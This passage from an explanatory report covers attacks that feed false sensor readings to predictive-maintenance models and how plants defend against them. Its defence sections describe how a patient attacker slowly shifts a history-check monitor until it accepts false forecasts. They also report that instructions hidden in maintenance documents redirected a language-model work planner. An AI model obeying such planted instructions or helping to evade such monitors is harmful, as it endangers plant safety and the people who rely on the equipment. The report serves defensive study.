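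The regional coordinator also had trouble with its state estimator, the kind of software that Liu and colleagues designed their attack to deceive. Their attack keeps the readings consistent, but in 2003 the software lacked correct information about lines that were out of service, so the readings did not fit and it could not produce a usable answer. An analyst had also left its automatic updates off after working on the problem.

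Mode and colleagues also relay an article's speculation about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The article suggested that someone on board or nearby could have used a sonic device to disturb the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's automatic nose-down system used readings from that sensor.

Indonesian investigators traced the first crash to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. It read about 21 degrees too high, and the mechanics who installed it did not catch the error. The same error was present on the previous flight, so an attacker with a sonic device would have had to produce the same steady offset on two flights over different routes. The sensor is also a vane that turns in the airflow, unlike the small accelerometers that sound can disturb.

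Investigators disagreed about why a sensor failed in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. Neither attributed the failure to an attack.

The crashes do show how much harm one false reading can do when an automatic system acts on it. Each aircraft had a second sensor that gave a very different reading, but the system that pushed the nose down used only one sensor at a time.

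### AI-written scripts and the cost of access

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of an active threat to a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who find poorly protected controllers through internet scanning services and then use AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include versions built for safety functions.

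The agencies report reconnaissance and preparation but no physical damage. They judge that the attackers are testing their methods and learning about particular plants in order to disrupt those plants later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) places the warning in a longer series about Iranian attacks on industrial equipment, though the agencies do not name a country in their description of this threat.

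To hide a failure, an attacker needs access to the plant and knowledge of its machines. AI has clearly made access easier. The agencies say it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts. Access was often easy already, since the intruders in Poland got into many devices with default passwords.

Attackers have needed many more resources to learn how the machines behave. Langner infers that Stuxnet's creators must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. An intruder needs far less preparation just to stop a turbine, but hiding a worn bearing requires knowing what healthy readings look like at every load and supplying them until the bearing fails.

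This second obstacle may now be shrinking too. An attacker who can read a controller's data can record normal operation, and such recordings were enough to mislead the detector Erba and colleagues tested. The agencies also report that the attackers use read access to learn about the plants they target. The attackers are gaining access to the data they would need to deceive a maintenance model, though none of this shows that anyone plans to do so.

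### Why an empty record is weak evidence

A successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary breakdown. The machine would fail, the records would show normal readings beforehand, and engineers would probably conclude that the model had missed the fault. That would seem reasonable, because models also miss faults without any attacker, as the pump detector in the study by Walker and colleagues did.

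People can easily misread even an obvious attack, as happened at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. The turbine stopped while contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant blamed their engineers and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that CERT staff suspected an attack because they knew about the others that day. Without those other attacks, the plant might never have learned the real cause.

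Much of the evidence had also disappeared. The attackers had damaged the device they entered through, and investigators could not recover any logs from it. The operators had unknowingly erased more logs when they reset the controllers to restart the plant. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska (2026) published the results in August, more than seven months after the attack. An attack that delayed a repair by several weeks would be harder to trace than this one, which stopped a turbine within minutes.

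Stuxnet went unrecognised for years. Somebody submitted the early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers found the later version in 2010 because it spread more aggressively. The early version used the more elaborate deception, and Langner thinks it might never have been discovered without the later one.

A lack of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred if most attacks go unrecognised or unpublished. If investigators recognise and publish a share *q* of such attacks, the chance that *n* independent attacks produce no public case is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were one in 20, ten attacks would leave no public case 60 per cent of the time, and even 58 attacks would leave none 5 per cent of the time. If *q* were one half, ten attacks would leave no public case only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Nobody knows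 the value of *q*, but the Polish and Iranian cases suggest that it is low.

Such attacks may also be rare. An attacker has to find a machine that is already wearing out, or damage one, and then wait for a failure whose timing is hard to predict. The intruders in Ukraine and Poland got immediate results by opening breakers and stopping controllers. Criminals who want a ransom have little use for a failure that nobody connects with them. Deceiving a maintenance model mainly suits someone who wants lasting damage and is willing to wait for it, as Stuxnet's creators apparently were.

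More cases might be found if plants reported failures they could not explain. CERT Polska draws this lesson from the smaller plant, where a report made only for information led to the discovery of the attack.

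## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

A defence can hold against an adaptive attacker only if it depends on something the attacker doesn't control. Retraining the model doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker still chooses the model's inputs. An automatic shutdown with its own sensor does, unless the attacker can also reach that sensor or the shutdown logic. The table lists the defences roughly from easiest to hardest to defeat, though the order can vary between plants.

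| Defence | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's inputs |
| Anomaly detector | The same inputs, within the detector's limits |
| Comparison with the machine's own history | The inputs over many cycles |
| Test commands | The readings, plus knowledge or control of the commands |
| Authenticated readings | The sensor's surroundings, or a device that holds a key |
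| A different physical quantity | A second set of sensors |
| Manual inspection | What the inspector finds |
| Independent protective trip | The trip's own sensor or logic |

### Training the model on false readings

Adversarial training adds falsified readings to the training data, labelled with the correct answers, so that the model learns to give those answers despite the false readings. When Habibollahi Najaf Abadi perturbed 20 per cent of the bearing data used for training, the lowest F1 score under attack rose to 0.9. Attacks had reduced the random forest's F1 by 0.17, but after adversarial training they reduced it by at most 0.1. F1 doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were missed failures.

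*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) makes a much larger claim, that adversarial training made jet-engine models up to 54 times more robust. This figure is the error an attack added before adversarial training divided by the error it added afterwards. On 37 engines from C-MAPSS, a convolutional network had a typical error of 7.92 cycles without an attack. One attack added 20.12 cycles before adversarial training and 0.37 cycles after it. The total error under attack therefore fell from about 28.0 cycles to 8.3, a factor of 3.4. The ratio of 54 is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 23.31 cycles for the same attack on the same undefended network.

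Kundu and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with approximate values during training. They describe this version as 11 times better than ordinary adversarial training, but 11 appears to be the difference between its ratio, 54, and the ordinary method's, 43. The approximation reduced the added error from 0.54 to 0.37 cycles.

On unaltered data, the typical error of the four networks rose only slightly, by 2.0 to 3.4 per cent with the approximate method and by 3.5 to 4.3 per cent with the ordinary one.

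However, these results are weak evidence about how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker. The networks were trained on the same four types of attack used to test them, and the test attacks may not have targeted the retrained networks. In a test with much larger changes to the readings, one retrained network was more accurate under attack, with a typical error of 5.65 cycles, than on unaltered data, where the error was 5.9 cycles. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should very rarely make that network more accurate. Kundu and colleagues also credit part of the protection to secrecy, since an attacker "may not be aware of such approximation in the model", but an adaptive attacker would be aware of it.

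Results from other fields are more modest. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks on network intrusion detectors from 0.56 to 0.25, but the benefit varied with the type of attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tested adversarial training on a model that helps align equipment in a particle accelerator, and accuracy under attack rose by 4.7 to 18.6 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered data, which adversarial training can reduce, also rose slightly, perhaps because the extra examples helped a model with little training data.

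Arunkumar and colleagues tested a retrained jet-engine model against a fixed and an adaptive attack. Adversarial training cut false alarms under the fixed attack, the universal perturbation, from 70.2 to 3.7 per cent of healthy windows. When the attacker recalculated the data changes using the retrained model, the rate rose back to 48.5 per cent. The model's typical error on unaltered data rose from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

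### Adding a detector

Adding a separate detector further constrains the attacker. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the centre of normal data, accounting for correlations between sensors. It caught the universal perturbation in every window. However, an attacker who knew its threshold evaded it in every window tried and could still cause false alarms in 50.4 per cent of healthy windows. The median undetected change in the forecast was 54.1 cycles.

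Another detector, which rejected a forecast when several models disagreed too widely about it, did worse. An attacker who kept the models in agreement caused false alarms in 92.5 per cent of healthy windows.

More elaborate detectors have so far been tested against weaker attackers. In *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework*, Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on public data from internet-connected devices. Ordinary network intrusions made up about 80 per cent of the attacks and false readings up to 20 per cent. A random forest missed 2.6 per cent of all attacks when the false readings were crude, and 16.9 per cent when they stayed close to each sensor's normal variation. Combining the forest with an autoencoder reduced the 16.9 per cent to 11.75 per cent.

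The large share of ordinary intrusions probably makes this result look better than it is. If all of the original 2.6 percentage points were missed intrusions, and the combined detector did no worse on intrusions, the other 9.15 points must be missed false readings. False readings made up at most 20 per cent of the attacks, so the detector would have missed at least 46 per cent of the false readings. The simulated attackers knew the limits of conventional checks but didn't optimise their readings against the new detector.

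*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a plant and predicts its readings. The detector compares the averages and correlations of the last 60 residuals, the differences between predicted and actual readings, with those of normal operation. An attacker would therefore have to imitate normal noise as well as produce plausible values. On recorded attacks from two water testbeds, the detector had a recall of 0.766 and 0.505. In one long, stealthy attack, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, about half the time a leading neural network took. The recordings predate the detector, so none of the attacks adapted to it.

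### Comparing a machine with its own history

ConfGuard, the monitor that Arunkumar and colleagues built, relies on a fact about machines. A worn part doesn't recover without a repair, so its remaining life can't rise, and in one cycle of use it falls by at most one cycle. (It can stay level for a healthy engine because of the 125-cycle cap.) The monitor applies this rule to each forecast as follows:

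1. It keeps the last forecasts that it accepted for the machine, 30 of them in the main version.
2. It subtracts from each forecast the number of cycles that have passed since then. When it checks for a rise, it leaves forecasts near the cap unchanged.
3. It takes the median of the results as the expected forecast. One bad value barely moves a median.
4. If the new forecast is too far above or below the expected one, the monitor passes the case to a person and keeps the forecast out of the history.

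A further limit rejects forecasts that are too close to zero or below it, given the model's usual error.

Suppose that a monitor keeps five forecasts and allows a difference of 18 cycles. A failing engine has this history:

| Cycles ago | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted forecast | 25 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 22 |
| Forecast carried forward to now | 20 | 18 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

The median of the bottom row is 20, so the monitor accepts a new forecast of up to 38 cycles. In the tests, the maintenance rule allowed "no action" only if the forecast was still above 60 cycles after subtracting a margin of 27.9, so the forecast had to be above about 88. If an attacker made the model predict 90 cycles, the forecast would pass a fixed check that accepts anything from 0 to 125, but the history check would reject it.

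A sudden, real deterioration can also trigger the monitor, because the forecast then falls by more than one cycle for each cycle that passes. This mistake is useful because a person will then check a machine that needs attention.

### Choosing how often the monitor interrupts people

Operators tend to switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often, so Arunkumar and colleagues let them set the rate. They run the monitor over complete records from engines that nobody has attacked, and note the share of each engine's windows that it sends to a person. They then widen the threshold until

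(sum of those shares + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ ρ,

where *m* is the number of engines and ρ is the rate that the operator will accept. With 50 engines and a rate of 5 per cent, the shares may add up to at most 0.05 × 51 − 1 = 1.55, an average of 3.1 per cent per engine. The extra 1 allows for the next engine, which might be unlike the others. It also means that the method needs at least 19 engines for a rate of 5 per cent. With 18, the left side would be 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, even if the monitor never interrupted anyone.

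Calibrating on separate windows would need less data than calibrating on whole records, but the monitor then rejects more unattacked windows than intended. A mistaken rejection leaves the history slightly out of date, which makes the next rejection more likely. A monitor with a five-forecast history, calibrated this way for a rate of 5 per cent, sent 14.0 per cent of unattacked windows to a person. Calibrating on whole records reduced that to 3.4 per cent. With a history of 30 forecasts, the rate was 2.7 per cent.

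The guarantee holds on average across engines. For one engine in ten, the monitor sent at least 7.6 per cent of the windows to a person. The engines used for calibration must also resemble those the monitor will be used on, and a power station with four large pumps can't supply 19 comparable records.

### What the history check stops

The history check did much better than the alternatives against a false pattern in a single window. The table shows the share of healthy windows in which each attack caused a false alarm.

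| Defence | Unattacked windows sent to a person | False alarms, fixed attack | False alarms, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Disagreement between models | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| History check, 30 forecasts | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector beat the history check on the fixed attack, so a test with only that attack would have favoured the wrong defence. The history check limits the forecast itself, whereas the detector limits only the Mahalanobis distance, so an attacker can stay within the detector's threshold while moving the forecast a long way.

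The same test also measured missed failures, which a fixed range of plausible forecasts does little to prevent. Here an attacker with one false window tries to turn a failing machine's result into "no action":

| Data | Failing windows open to attack, fixed range | Failing windows open to attack, history check |
|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS FD001, one operating condition | 15.1% | 0% |
| C-MAPSS FD004, six operating conditions | 80.8% | 9.9% |
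| Compressed-air unit on the Porto metro | 50.0% | 18.3% |

Forecasts for the FD004 engines vary more from cycle to cycle, so the monitor has to tolerate larger jumps. The metro data are real but contain only two failures, too few for the calibration method. On these data, the monitor had to allow jumps of 2.5 days. Maintenance was due when two days remained, so a tolerance that wide can't fully protect the maintenance threshold.

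### What a patient attacker can do

An attacker with more time can shift the history that the monitor compares new forecasts against. In the five-forecast monitor, suppose the expected forecast for a healthy engine is 100 cycles, and the attacker makes the model predict 82, then 81, then 80. The monitor accepts all three because each is exactly 18 below the expected forecast for that cycle. Three of the five forecasts in the history are now false, so the median drops to 79. The attacker can then continue with 61, 60 and 59, and on the seventh cycle the monitor accepts a forecast of 40, when the true figure is 94.

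A forecast of 40 cycles is low enough to cause a false alarm. The maintenance rule printed in the paper calls for immediate work only when the forecast is negative, but the results fit a rule that calls for it whenever the forecast is below about 53 cycles.

In the full test, the patient attacker caused a false alarm in 63.8 per cent of healthy windows, compared with 100 per cent under a fixed range. Like the earlier figures for this idealised attacker, this is an upper limit. With a five-forecast history, the figure rose to 86.8 per cent, because the attacker needs fewer false values to move the median. Making that monitor sensitive enough to send 16.5 per cent of unattacked windows to a person only lowered the figure to 77.5 per cent.

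These results don't show that the history check is better than the Mahalanobis detector against a patient attacker. The detector doesn't keep a history that an attacker could gradually shift, so patience doesn't help the attacker, and its 50.4 per cent figure comes from a different test.

The figure for missed failures is more worrying. This attacker could hide 22.1 per cent of failing windows with no monitor, and the history check did not change that figure. The check had stopped every such attack in a single FD001 window, but it made no difference once the attacker had time. The attacker could not hide more failures because the model's forecasts were harder to push up than down. A plant whose model is easier to push up might miss more than 22.1 per cent of its failing windows, and nothing in this test suggests that the history check would prevent that. The patient attacker is also the more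 realistic one for maintenance, since bearings and gears wear out over days or weeks.

### Repairs and side effects

The obvious defence is to compare each forecast with something the attacker can't rewrite. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the history only when a person inspected the engine. Inspections every 25 cycles reduced the false alarms caused by the patient attacker from 63.8 to 48.0 per cent of healthy windows. Inspections every 50 cycles raised them slightly, to 65.5 per cent, because the last inspection was too old to predict the engine's present state. The researchers didn't report the effect on missed failures.

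An attacker may also want to trigger the monitor. False readings designed to do this sent 96.1 per cent of cases to a person, and each case takes up a planner's time. Such an attack is easy to notice, but a plant needs a rule for what happens when planners can't keep up.

ConfGuard's other part checks the language model that plans the work. It works out the right action from the forecast, rejects an order that differs, and gives the planner one more try. Instructions hidden in maintenance documents had changed the planner's decision in 29 per cent of the tests, and this check reduced that to zero. When the sensor readings were false, however, using this check alone raised harmful orders from 54 to 88 per cent of the cases where one was possible, because it overruled the planner's cautious orders for an inspection. Adding the history check reduced the figure to 12 per cent.

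Neither part protects the rest of the work order. Hidden instructions still corrupted details such as part numbers in 16 per cent of the tests, until Arunkumar and colleagues added a third check, which verifies where each value came from.

### Testing a sensor with a command

Operators can also test sensors by changing what a machine is doing and checking whether the readings follow. Andersson and Dán (2026) developed this idea for control systems in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*. Their method estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack. When that probability is neither high nor low, the controller sends the command that should make true and false readings differ most. If a sensor then looks compromised, the controller ignores it. On an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, the method clearly outperformed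 the alternatives they tried, especially during long attacks.

In a pump room, an operator might briefly change the motor's speed and check that vibration and current change with it. Replayed readings would fail this check because the recording doesn't contain the speed change. An attacker who subtracts a fixed amount from the live readings could pass if the machine responds to a command the same way whatever its condition, because the true and falsified vibration would then change by the same amount. Andersson and Dán's method depends on machines whose response varies with their condition.

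These defences also assume that the attacker can't alter the commands. Stuxnet's code ran inside the controllers, where it could have detected a test and faked the expected response.

### Authenticated readings

Authentication prevents an intruder on the network from replacing a reading. The sender calculates a short code from the reading, a counter and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder without the key could calculate a valid checksum for a changed reading, but not a valid code. The counter lets the receiver detect an old message that has been sent again.

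A message authentication code proves where a reading came from but not that it is true, so it cannot detect tampering at the sensor itself or by an intruder who controls a device that holds the key. The receiver usually discards the code after checking it, so it offers no protection against later changes to readings in the historian. If the plant stored a digital signature with each reading, it could check the reading again before the model used it.

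A plant may not have to authenticate every sensor. In the simplified power-grid model described earlier, protecting a basic set of meters was enough to expose false readings from the others. Few machines can be described by equations as exact as that model's, so the result is a reason to protect a pump's most informative sensors first, but it doesn't prove that protecting them will be enough.

### A different physical quantity

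A second vibration sensor next to the first helps if one breaks, but the same interference or intruder can falsify both readings. If the second sensor instead measures a different quantity, such as motor current, temperature or metal in the oil, the attacker must understand how the fault affects each quantity and falsify the readings consistently.

Checking one measured quantity against another fails as a defence when the second quantity doesn't respond to the fault. On the helicopter G-REDL, metal reached the oil while the vibration indicators stayed normal. Anyone who treated the normal vibration as proof of health would have been wrong, even with no attacker involved.

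The other quantity can also respond too late. Suppose that vibration gives 68 hours' warning of a bearing failure, as in the laboratory run, and temperature gives 12. If the plant needs 48 hours to arrange a repair, an attacker can prevent a planned repair by falsifying only the vibration readings. The temperature warning still leaves time for an orderly stop, which may save the pump but would disrupt production.

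The second quantity also needs its own route to the person who decides, one that doesn't pass through the same historian.

### Manual inspection

A technician who listens to a bearing, takes an oil sample or holds a portable gauge against the casing doesn't use the monitoring pipeline, so an attacker on the network can't alter what the technician finds. False readings might still lead a planner to cancel the visit, but inspections on a fixed schedule avoid that problem.

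The weakness of inspections is the time between them, which replaces s in the formula for a useful warning, I − s − d ≥ L. With a warning of 68 hours and a repair that takes 48 hours to arrange, somebody would have to inspect the bearing at least every 20 hours. Inspection is therefore a strong defence against slow faults but impractical for fast faults on hundreds of machines.

People also misread what they find, as the engineers did with G-REDL's metal particle. Staff need practice, and the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies warns that relying heavily on AI can make them lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

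### An independent protective trip

The protective trip is usually the last defence. To defeat it, an attacker has to reach its sensor or its logic, as attackers did with Triton and in Poland, and apparently with Stuxnet.

A trip should therefore have its own sensor, wiring and logic, and no connection through which someone on the monitoring network could change its settings. Plant staff can check all of this from drawings and by inspection, without predicting the attack. This is more reliable than estimating how a neural network will behave under an unknown perturbation.

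Even a fully independent trip misses faults it doesn't measure, and it acts too late to allow a planned repair. Stopping the machine may not be possible on an aircraft in flight, so inspections before take-off matter more.

### What the official guidance recommends

The December 2025 guidance covers AI in operational technology generally, and several of its recommendations bear directly on false readings:

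- Operators should have failsafes that return an AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for making that switch.
- AI should have little active control of equipment without a person in the loop. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.
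- The plant should push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent way into the plant network.
- Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, and regular tests should include adversarial inputs and poisoned data.

Pushing data out from the plant to the AI system limits what an intruder in that system can do to the plant, but it doesn't stop false sensor readings from reaching the AI system. The other measures mostly add evidence or people from outside the model, an approach the experiments support.

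The guidance covers missed failures less thoroughly. In its worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that equipment "could be replaced prematurely", which is the result of a false alarm. To monitor a maintenance model, the guidance suggests an algorithm that looks for outliers in the model's predictions, but an attacker who hides a failure wants those predictions to look ordinary. The audit trail it recommends would be more useful, at least to investigators afterwards.

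CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. Their guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties.

### Which duties are binding

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on this kind of attack. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires risk management, data governance, human oversight and an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity article names poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

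Those duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is August 2028. The duties themselves did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the law applying in part now and in full in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gained time for itself.

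It is also unclear how many maintenance models the Act will cover. Its high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model whose warnings protect people from a bursting turbine might count as a safety component, but one that only saves money on spare parts probably wouldn't, even though an attacker could use either to hide the same fault. The Act leaves aircraft and railways largely to their own safety laws, and it covers a factory's model mainly when the model is a safety component of a regulated product.

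Other binding rules cover the plant around the model. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in sectors such as energy, transport and water to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. In North America, mandatory reliability standards set security requirements for the bulk power grid. Such rules can make it harder for an intruder to reach the historian or a controller, but they don't require operators to test whether a maintenance model would still detect a worn bearing after such an intrusion.

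The AI Act's high-risk duties generally apply to a system already in service only if its design changes significantly after the December 2027 deadline. A plant that installs a maintenance model before then and leaves its design unchanged could keep using it without ever having to show that it resists false readings.

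## How much does a missed failure cost, and what is protection worth?

A missed failure can cost anything from the price of a new bearing to billions of dollars. Protection against false readings is usually worth buying for the few machines whose failure would be very expensive or would kill people. For a large fleet of cheap machines, protection can easily cost more than the failures it prevents.

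### What an operator pays for

Repair after a missed failure usually costs more than a planned repair because the damage is worse and the crew and spare part are needed at short notice. A broken part may also wreck the parts around it. The plant loses output while the machine stands idle. The operator may then owe penalties to a regulator, and compensation to people who were hurt or lost money. An attack adds the cost of rechecking every machine that relied on the same data once the operator discovers that some readings were false.

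Insurance claims provide some of the best figures on the cost of energy equipment failures. AXIS Capital's *Offshore Report* (2026) covers claims from offshore wind farms since 2021. More than two thirds of the turbine claims, by number, were for damage to the drive train, the part of a turbine that includes the gearbox, generator and main bearings. Claims Journal gives the average claim as $2.1 million for a gearbox, $1.9 million for a generator and about $1.5 million for blade damage. Claims for the cables that carry power ashore averaged $18.8 million, largely because of lost revenue.

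These averages probably overstate the cost of a typical fault. Nearly all the policies pay only after physical damage, and operators don't usually claim for small repairs.

A fire in west London shows how far the losses from one machine's failure can spread. In 2018, a test found moisture in a transformer at National Grid's North Hyde substation, in one of the insulated fittings where a conductor enters the casing. Electrical Review's *Heathrow mulls legal action against National Grid for fire shutdown* (2025) reports that National Grid's guidance classed such a reading as an imminent fault that required a replacement. The company put off the maintenance, and the substation caught fire on 20 March 2025.

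The fire closed Heathrow airport. IET's *Heathrow blackout traced to long standing unaddressed substation fault* reports that airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and that the fire affected over 70,000 other homes, businesses and services, including a hospital. The energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), opened an enforcement investigation, and Heathrow considered suing. Most of the people who lost money didn't own the transformer, so a price per failure based on National Grid's repair bill would leave out their losses.

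A regulator can also penalise poor maintenance itself. In March 2026 National Grid agreed to pay £20 million over another substation, Harker in Cumbria, according to Ofgem (2026). New Power's *NGET agrees substation actions* reports that the company accepted failings in how it monitored, maintained and repaired the site between 2016 and 2021.

In transport, Norfolk Southern expected the East Palestine derailment to cost it nearly $2.2 billion, about half of it in legal costs and settlements, according to Value the Markets' *Norfolk Southern CEO optimistic about 2025 after solid fourth quarter*. By the end of 2025 the railway had recognised about $1.1 billion in insurance recoveries and exhausted its liability cover for the accident.

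### Factory downtime figures come mostly from vendors

Most published figures for the cost of factory downtime come from companies that sell maintenance products or software, and the figures are based largely on surveys. *World's Largest Manufacturers Lose Almost $1 Trillion a Year to Machine Failures* (2021) reports Senseye's study. Siemens, which now sells Senseye's software, published *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), and Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* quotes that report's hourly figure for car plants. The other surveys are by ABB (*Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*), Copia Automation (2025) and Fluke (described in Maintworld's *What Unplanned Downtime Really Costs*).

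| Vendor | Basis of the figure | Cost of unplanned downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Senseye | 72 multinational companies | $532,000 an hour on average |
| Siemens | 181 professionals in four sectors | $2.3 million an hour at a car plant |
| ABB | 3,600 senior decision-makers | At least $10,000 an hour (83% of them), up to $500,000 (76%) |
| Copia Automation | 200 industrial leaders | $3.63 million an hour on average |
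| Fluke | 600 respondents in Germany, the UK and the US | Up to $852 million a week for the whole industry |

Estimates of downtime costs depend partly on who is asked. In Copia Automation's survey, executives put the cost at $4.29 million an hour and managers at $2.84 million. Some figures are also used outside their original context. An often quoted $260,000 an hour comes from a 2016 study of business IT, as Reliamag's *The Real Cost of Unplanned Downtime in Manufacturing* (2026) points out.

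None of these numbers is the cost of one machine's failure. Senseye counted lost revenue, penalties, idle staff and restarting lines. But lost revenue overstates the loss if the plant saves on materials or makes up the production later, and the failure of a pump with a working standby may not reduce output. A plant should estimate its own figure. A failure that costs $50,000 equals five hours of downtime at $10,000 an hour, or 78 seconds at the car-plant rate.

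### When to intervene

Let *p* be the probability that a machine fails before the next decision, *F* the cost of a failure and *C* the cost of intervening now. Waiting costs *pF* on average, so the plant should intervene when *pF* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *F*.

Arunkumar and colleagues assumed that an unnecessary maintenance job costs $200 and a missed failure costs $50,000. At those costs, the threshold for maintenance is a failure probability of 200/50,000, or 0.4 per cent. If a machine's true chance of failing is 5 per cent, waiting costs $2,500 on average. To prevent the repair, an attacker has to push the model's estimate below 0.4 per cent.

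Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* that the rule ignores everything after the next decision, including the lower maintenance costs of a new part. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) warns that the rule's threshold can perform poorly and recommends using past data to find a better one.

The error can be large when decisions are frequent. Suppose a wearing part is due for a $200 replacement every 200 days. Postponing the replacement by one day saves about $1, while a failure would cost $49,800 more than a planned replacement. The plant should then replace the part once its risk of failing that day exceeds about 1/49,800, or 0.002 per cent, which is far below 0.4 per cent.

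To compare forecasting models, Kamariotis and colleagues divide the average maintenance cost of a part by its average life. In the same example, an operator with a perfect forecast would replace every part just before it failed, at a cost of about $1.00 a day. Replacing every part after 180 days, 10 per cent too early, would raise the cost to $1.11. If one part in 100 also ran to failure because someone had hidden the warning, it would rise to $3.87. A small share of missed failures can therefore cost much more than routinely replacing parts early.

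Choosing a model by its F1 score can hide this difference. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018), repairing a group of devices only after they failed cost $539,055 in the base case. The model with the best F1 score raised the cost to $648,749, while a model chosen by cost lowered it to $517,985. In all nine versions of the test, choosing by F1 score cost 6 to 35 per cent more than using no predictions.

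Operators can also set the alarm threshold by cost. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) priced a missed failure at 50 times a false alarm and tried probability thresholds from 1 to 99 per cent to find the cheapest. At that ratio, raising an alarm whenever staying silent has the higher expected cost would give a threshold of about 2 per cent, compared with the usual default of 50 per cent.

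### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Suppose an operator has 1,000 machines, of which 20 begin to fail each year. The model warns of 18 of them. If an attack suppresses 15 per cent of those warnings, the operator has 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 more failures a year. At $50,000 each, they cost $135,000 a year.

The history check that Arunkumar and colleagues built sent 2.7 per cent of unattacked decisions to a person. (That this matches the 2.7 failures is a coincidence.) They priced each of these cases at $45, for half an hour of a planner's time. With one decision per machine per day, the check costs

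1,000 × 365 × 0.027 × $45 ≈ $443,000 a year.

That is almost 5,000 hours of work, enough for two or three full-time planners. Even if an attack is certain and the check stops it completely, the check pays for itself only if a failure costs more than about $164,000 ($443,000 / 2.7).

With weekly decisions, the check costs only about $63,000 a year. An attack that may never happen raises the break-even point, because the operator pays for the check every year regardless:

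| Decisions | Yearly cost of the check | Break-even cost of a failure, attack certain | 10% chance of attack a year | 1% chance of attack a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | $443,000 | $164,000 | $1.6 million | $16.4 million |
| Weekly | $63,000 | $23,400 | $234,000 | $2.3 million |

At $50,000 per failure, the weekly check pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above about 47 per cent a year, and the daily check never does. But weekly decisions suit only slow faults, because a bearing that gives 68 hours' warning could fail between one decision and the next.

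If the example's other figures stayed the same, an average offshore gearbox claim of $2.1 million would justify the daily check at an attack probability of about 8 per cent. However, sending a crew out to sea costs far more than the $200 assumed in the example.

### What the example leaves out

The 15 per cent is the weakest number in the example because it is roughly the share of failing C-MAPSS time windows, not machines, that an attacker with one false window could turn into "no action". A failing machine gets a new decision every day, so hiding one warning delays the repair by a day unless the attacker also hides the next.

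The example assumes that the vulnerable windows are concentrated in a few machines, which may then give no warning at all. If the windows are instead scattered across many machines, nearly every machine will still give a warning in time, and the true number of extra failures will be close to zero. The estimate of 2.7 extra failures may therefore be much too high. It could also be too low, because the most useful warnings come early, when the forecast is closest to the healthy range and probably easiest to push up.

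The example also assumes that the history check works, but the check made no difference against a patient attacker, who could hide 22.1 per cent of failing windows. At that rate, the fleet would have about four extra failures, costing $199,000 on top of what the operator paid for the check.

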